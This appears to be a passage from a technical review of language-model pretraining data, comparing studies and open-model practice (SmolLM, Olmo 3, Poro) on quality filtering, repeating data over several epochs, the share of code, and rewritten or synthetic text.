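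Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, found the same pattern in German, which has far less web text than English. They scored 496 million web documents for coherence, information and educational value, and kept the 5% that passed all three filters, or 28 billion tokens. With 100 billion training tokens, a 350-million-parameter model trained on the filtered set for 3.6 epochs averaged 39.2% on six tasks, compared with 34.4% for one trained on random web text for a single epoch. The difference was slightly larger at one billion parameters, and the filtered set still gave better results after 7.2 epochs.

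Some of the advantage may come from the tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Each dataset had its own tokenizer, and the ones built on filtered text encoded the same German test text in about 5% fewer tokens. The choice of filter mattered far more. Training on another group's "high-quality" German selection, repeated 4.8 times, gave a score of 33.1%, lower than training on random text.

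### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, reached the opposite conclusion by fixing the raw text rather than the amount of training and looking for the lowest loss that any model could reach with it. Their pool was 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most of these datasets. They compared it with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text, and trained models of up to one billion parameters for as long as further training helped.

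The unfiltered pool was the worst choice at low compute, but for models with at least 330 million parameters it eventually beat all five filters. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, but the pool still won when Mohri and colleagues gave that filter 100 million tokens. Even adding documents with their words in random order improved a 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion training tokens, presumably because they still show which words occur together.

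Larger pools require much more compute. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one epoch of the 670-million-token pool to overtake RefinedWeb-style filtering, but about ten epochs of a 10-billion-token pool. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that a pool of 240 trillion tokens would need about 10^30 arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. This figure is very uncertain because it extends the trend from pools of 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger. The small pools also contained few duplicates, so the experiment provides little evidence about deduplication at full scale.

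Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, tested a case in between. At any number of repeats, their models did better with more strictly filtered text. But one pass over raw text beat 32 passes over strictly filtered text. They expect a moderate filter to beat both. The comparison is realistic for someone with little text, since the strict filter kept less than one token in 40.

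They worked mostly on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks and use only a few for each token. The smallest of these models began to perform worse at four repeats of the data, while ordinary models with the same number of active parameters could handle about eight. The damage depended on the total number of parameters, including those unused for a given token. Developers training such models therefore have less room to filter strictly and repeat what remains.

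Jha and colleagues found that weight decay made almost no difference, unlike Fang and colleagues, but that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped a lot. The disagreement about weight decay may come from scale, since Fang and colleagues' models were much larger. However, Lovelace and colleagues also found that strong weight decay reduces the harm from repetition.

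### Scarce compute or scarce text

Chai and Xiong distinguish two ways of testing repetition, and the distinction explains much of this disagreement. In a compute-matched test, the number of training tokens is fixed and repeated text takes the place of fresh text. In a data-matched test, the unique text is fixed and extra epochs add compute. The studies of filtering divide along similar lines:

| Study | Held fixed | Filtered text | Measure | Winner |
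|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, C4 at 4.2B | Training tokens | Top 25%, 2 epochs | 19 tasks | Filtered |
| Fang and colleagues | Training tokens | Top 10%, 10 epochs | 22 tasks | Filtered |
| Aynetdinov and colleagues | Training tokens | Top 5%, 3.6–7.2 epochs | 6 tasks | Filtered |
| Jha and colleagues | Training tokens | Top 2.4%, 32 epochs | Loss | Unfiltered |
| Mohri and colleagues | Raw text | Five filters, many epochs | Loss | Unfiltered |

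Selecting the best text makes sense when compute is scarce, because the model can only train on part of what is available. If text is scarce and compute is plentiful, the model will exhaust the best text and can still learn something from the rest. Jha and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because 32 passes is well beyond the range in which repetition does little harm.

The results also depend on how models are evaluated. The three studies whose results favor filtering evaluated models on tasks, and the two whose results don't relied mainly on loss. Muennighoff and colleagues' perplexity-filtered C4 model had a higher held-out loss than comparable unfiltered models but scored about three points higher on the tasks. However, the choice of measure can't fully explain Mohri and colleagues' result, because two of their three test sets were educational or textbook-like, which should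 have favored filtered text, and three easy benchmarks showed roughly the same trend, with more noise.

How many times a model can usefully train on a filtered dataset may also depend on the dataset's subject. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated mathematical text could largely replace fresh text, while Wikipedia text remained useful for two passes, after which results were much worse. Jha and colleagues found nearly the same decline for web pages, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia, so the effect of subject is unsettled.

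A developer with little raw text could gain less from the perplexity filter than Muennighoff and colleagues did. In an 84-billion-token training run, keeping the top quarter of 84 billion raw C4 tokens would require four epochs, which barely hurt the performance of unfiltered models. With only 21 billion raw tokens, filtering would increase the number of epochs from four to 16. Unfiltered models scored 2.2 points lower at 14 epochs than at four, so most of the filter's three-point gain would probably disappear.

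## Data mixes in later open models

Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers to repeat scarce text for about four epochs, use code for up to half the mix, and filter only noisy data. Developers of later open models cite the paper mainly for the four-epoch figure. They usually cite other work as their reason for adding code, keep code far below half the mix, and filter strictly even when their text is already fairly clean.

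### Who adopted the four-epoch figure

Muennighoff and colleagues point to StarCoder2, a family of programming models, as an example of repeating data successfully when training on trillions of tokens. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) credits them for the choice to train for four to five epochs. The 15-billion-parameter model trained for 4.49 epochs on 913 billion unique tokens, and the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters trained for 4.98 and 5.31 epochs on smaller sets.

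This is weak support for the figure because there was no run on 4.1 trillion fresh tokens to compare with. Also, about 85% of the largest model's data was source code, while the repetition formula was fitted to English web text. The models were small for the amount of data they had, which should make repetition safer. The ratio R·N/U in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty is 0.6 for a 4.2-billion-parameter model that sees 21 billion tokens four times, and about 0.06 for the largest StarCoder2.

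In *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality*, Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues (2024) describe training a 34-billion-parameter model when they had only 32 billion tokens of Finnish and the compute-optimal amount of data was about 700 billion tokens. Citing the four-epoch rule, they repeated the Finnish four times. They filled most of the rest of a trillion-token run with one pass over 542 billion tokens of English and one and a half passes over 208 billion tokens of code. Code made up about a third of the mix, an idea they credit to Madaan and colleagues (2022) rather than to Muennighoff et al.

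Poro averaged 66.3 on Finnish tests, against 49.7 for the best earlier Finnish-only model, which had trained for eight epochs. Repetition probably explains little of the gap. Poro overtook the older model after training on only 100 billion tokens, perhaps 13 billion of them Finnish, which is less than half of one pass through its Finnish data. English, code and Poro's larger size must account for most of the early lead. The mix also did little harm to Poro's English. It scored 50.6 on English tests, between two models of similar size that had trained on a trillion tokens of mostly English text (49.9 and 52.6).

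*LLMs for Extremely Low-Resource Finno-Ugric Languages* (2024) tested the four-epoch figure while continuing to train a model on very small datasets. Four epochs gave better held-out perplexity than one, but results at eight suggested overfitting, so the developers capped repetition at four.

Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, used the figure to plan a whole training run. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 11 trillion tokens and tried to keep most datasets within four to five epochs. They cite Aryabumi and colleagues as their reason for including code. To make their 250-billion-token code dataset last, they limited code to 10% of the first 6 trillion tokens, then raised it to 20% for the next 2 trillion, which comes to four passes over the dataset.

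These adoptions are not fully independent endorsements. Colin Raffel and Thomas Wolf co-wrote both the original paper and *SmolLM2*, and Sampo Pyysalo co-wrote the original paper and the Poro report.

Other developers repeated data a similar number of times, but for different reasons. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a late training stage that repeated mathematics and question-and-answer data twice in a 100-billion-token mix and four times in a 300-billion-token one. The stated reason was to keep the proportions of the sources roughly constant as the mix grew.

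### How much code developers use

The table below compares five general-purpose models. *Olmo 3* (2025) and Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) document their own mixes. The figures for Marin, another open model, come from *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026), which reused several published mixes. Most of the repetition figures are the number of tokens used divided by the size of the dataset.

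| Model | Code share | Repetition | Filtering and deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B | About 33% | Finnish 4×, code 1.5×, English 1× | Cleaned, deduplicated datasets |
| SmolLM2 | 10%, then 20%, 24% in last stage | First code dataset 4× | Web text selected by quality classifiers |
| SmolLM3 | 12%, 15%, 24% | Two math datasets 3.5× and 5.9× in first stage | Web text selected by quality classifiers |
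| Olmo 3 | 6.9% in first stage | Code 3×, math web pages 4.5× | Three rounds of deduplication, then quality classifiers |
| Marin | 6.1% in first stage | – | Web text selected by a quality classifier |

Some developers don't publish enough about their data mixes to be included. *The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face's guide to how it built SmolLM3, describes Qwen3's training as 30 trillion tokens of general data followed by 5 trillion with more science and code, but gives no percentage for code.

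The playbook also explains SmolLM3's code share. The team began with 25% code, following Aryabumi and colleagues, but scores fell significantly on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge (difficult science questions) and MMLU. With 10% code, English scores were no better than with no code, but the team kept the 10% because they wanted the model to write programs.

These trials used 3-billion-parameter models and 50 to 100 billion tokens, a scale close to that of the experiments behind the 50% figure. The two sets of results conflict less than the recommendations based on them, because the drop on HellaSwag matches the one in Muennighoff and colleagues' tables. A developer who cares mainly about benchmarks like HellaSwag has little reason to use as much as 50% code.

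Ben Allal and colleagues first included code partly because earlier work had linked it to better reasoning, then doubled its share after seeing poor programming scores at 6 trillion tokens. Between the end of the first stage and the end of training, the average programming score rose from 8.9 to 23.2, and the average for knowledge and reasoning rose from 55.5 to 60.2. More code evidently didn't prevent progress in English, though the model also received more training and better data. Only the Poro team added code mainly to make up for missing text, and they treated their model's programming ability as a bonus.

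The share of code in the SmolLM models' training data was also highest at the end of training, when data has a particularly strong influence on the finished model. Over the whole run, code averaged only about 14% of SmolLM3's data. Muennighoff and colleagues mixed code evenly throughout training, so their results don't show how much code a short final stage can include before performance suffers.

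### Strict filtering and deliberate repetition

Practice departs furthest from the paper's advice on filtering. SmolLM2's web text came from FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier rated educational, and DCLM, which has 3.8 trillion tokens selected by a different classifier. Ben Allal and colleagues took 60% of the web text from FineWeb-Edu during the first 8 trillion training tokens. Training therefore made about three passes over FineWeb-Edu and less than one over DCLM.

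They filtered code in the same way, favoring well-documented, educational programs. The resulting dataset, Stack-Edu, contains about 125 billion of the original 450 billion tokens. In a test of the filter, the score on Python problems rose from 20.7 to 25.6.

The success of these classifiers is consistent with the gain from perplexity filtering on C4. It doesn't directly refute the original paper's advice, though, because the classifiers work differently from the paper's perplexity filter.

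Hugging Face cites the paper as a reason not to filter data too heavily. Training on 11 trillion tokens of only the best text would have meant repeating it many times, so the team mixed higher- and lower-quality data and saved some of the best for later stages.

*Olmo 3* cites the paper when explaining its approach to deduplication. The developers first removed exact copies of web pages, then near-copies, then repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, keeping at least one copy of each passage. This cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

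The developers accepted Fang and colleagues' finding that widely copied pages tend to be better, but they used a classifier instead of the number of copies to decide which pages to repeat. They cite Muennighoff and colleagues as showing that returns fall quickly after a handful of repeats. The resulting dataset has few accidental copies and deliberately repeats the best pages.

They also left BoolQ out of their main tests because models tended to swing between predicting the more common answer and the less common one. The same swings may explain why BoolQ scores collapsed for models trained on deduplicated C4.

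### Olmo 3 against the paper's limits

Olmo 3's published token counts make it possible to check a large training mix against the paper's limits. The first stage drew 5.93 trillion tokens from a pool of 9.31 trillion. Three sources were smaller than the amount used:

| Source | Unique tokens | Tokens used | Passes | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 137B | 409B | 3.0 | 392B |
| Math web pages | 34.1B | 152B | 4.5 | 140B |
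| arXiv papers | 21.4B | 50.8B | 2.4 | 49B |

The last column applies the effective-token formula with R\* = 15.4. By that estimate, repeating these sources was equivalent to losing about 30 billion fresh tokens, or 0.5% of the mix. If each repeated token were worth only 0.59 of a fresh one, the lowest value Chai and Xiong measured over four epochs, the loss would be about 170 billion tokens, or 3%. Neither figure includes repetition of the best general web pages, which doesn't show up in the totals because the mix left out so much other web text.

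The code share is much further from the paper's limit. Making half the mix code would have taken 2.97 trillion tokens, or almost 22 epochs of the 137 billion available. At four epochs, code could have filled only about 9% of the mix. The advice to use up to half code therefore conflicts with the four-epoch limit when developers filter their code strictly. With StarCoder2's less strictly filtered collection of about 900 billion tokens, reaching the same 2.97 trillion would have taken only 3.3 epochs.

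The supply of code probably didn't limit its share to 6.9%, however. The developers trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixes, used the results to predict performance on a set of tasks that included programming, and chose the mix with the best predicted average. They avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times. Code as a whole stayed below that range, although the limit may have constrained individual programming languages. The search raised code from 1.5% of the pool to 6.9% of the mix, but models a thousand times larger might do best with a different share.

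The four-epoch figure may also be too strict for a mix like this. Muennighoff and colleagues repeated whole datasets and warned that their formula might need changing when only part of the data repeats. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* reports that a scarce dataset can be reused 15 to 20 times when it is mixed with plentiful general text, depending on dataset size, model size and compute budget.

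### Rewritten and synthetic text

Developers can also stretch a small dataset by having a language model rewrite it, so that each further pass has different wording. For example, in SmolLM3's second training stage, Hugging Face devoted 10% of 2 trillion tokens to mathematics, but its two most strictly filtered math datasets held a total of only 18.5 billion tokens. Filling the allocation from those alone would have taken about 11 passes. The team added MegaMath, which includes rewritten documents and questions and answers written by a model.

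SmolLM3's results don't show how much the rewriting contributed, because the stage introduced several new datasets together. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* reports that documents with the same meaning increasingly act as duplicates as models improve, so rewriting may become less useful. Model-written text can also be in short supply. In a later stage, SmolLM3 trained for four epochs on 35 billion tokens of reasoning examples that included solutions written by another model.

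The Olmo 3 developers excluded question-and-answer data and other task-formatted text from the first stage. They argued that there was usually too little such data to matter at that scale, even with synthetic generation, and that its large effect on test scores would make other data choices harder to judge.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested a different kind of synthetic data, with no natural language. They trained models for 500 steps on sequences of interleaved brackets before starting on ordinary text. For 3-billion-parameter models, this saved at least 21 billion tokens of later training. Scores rose by at least 0.6 points in nine of twelve combinations of model size and data mix, but the Olmo 3 mix showed no gain at 3 billion parameters. Most configurations had only one run.

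The gain from bracket training did not depend on how much code and mathematics the later mix contained, so those sources don't appear to replace it. Along with this gain, the models got better at retrieving information from earlier in a text, which is close to the skill that Muennighoff and colleagues suspected models were learning from Python.
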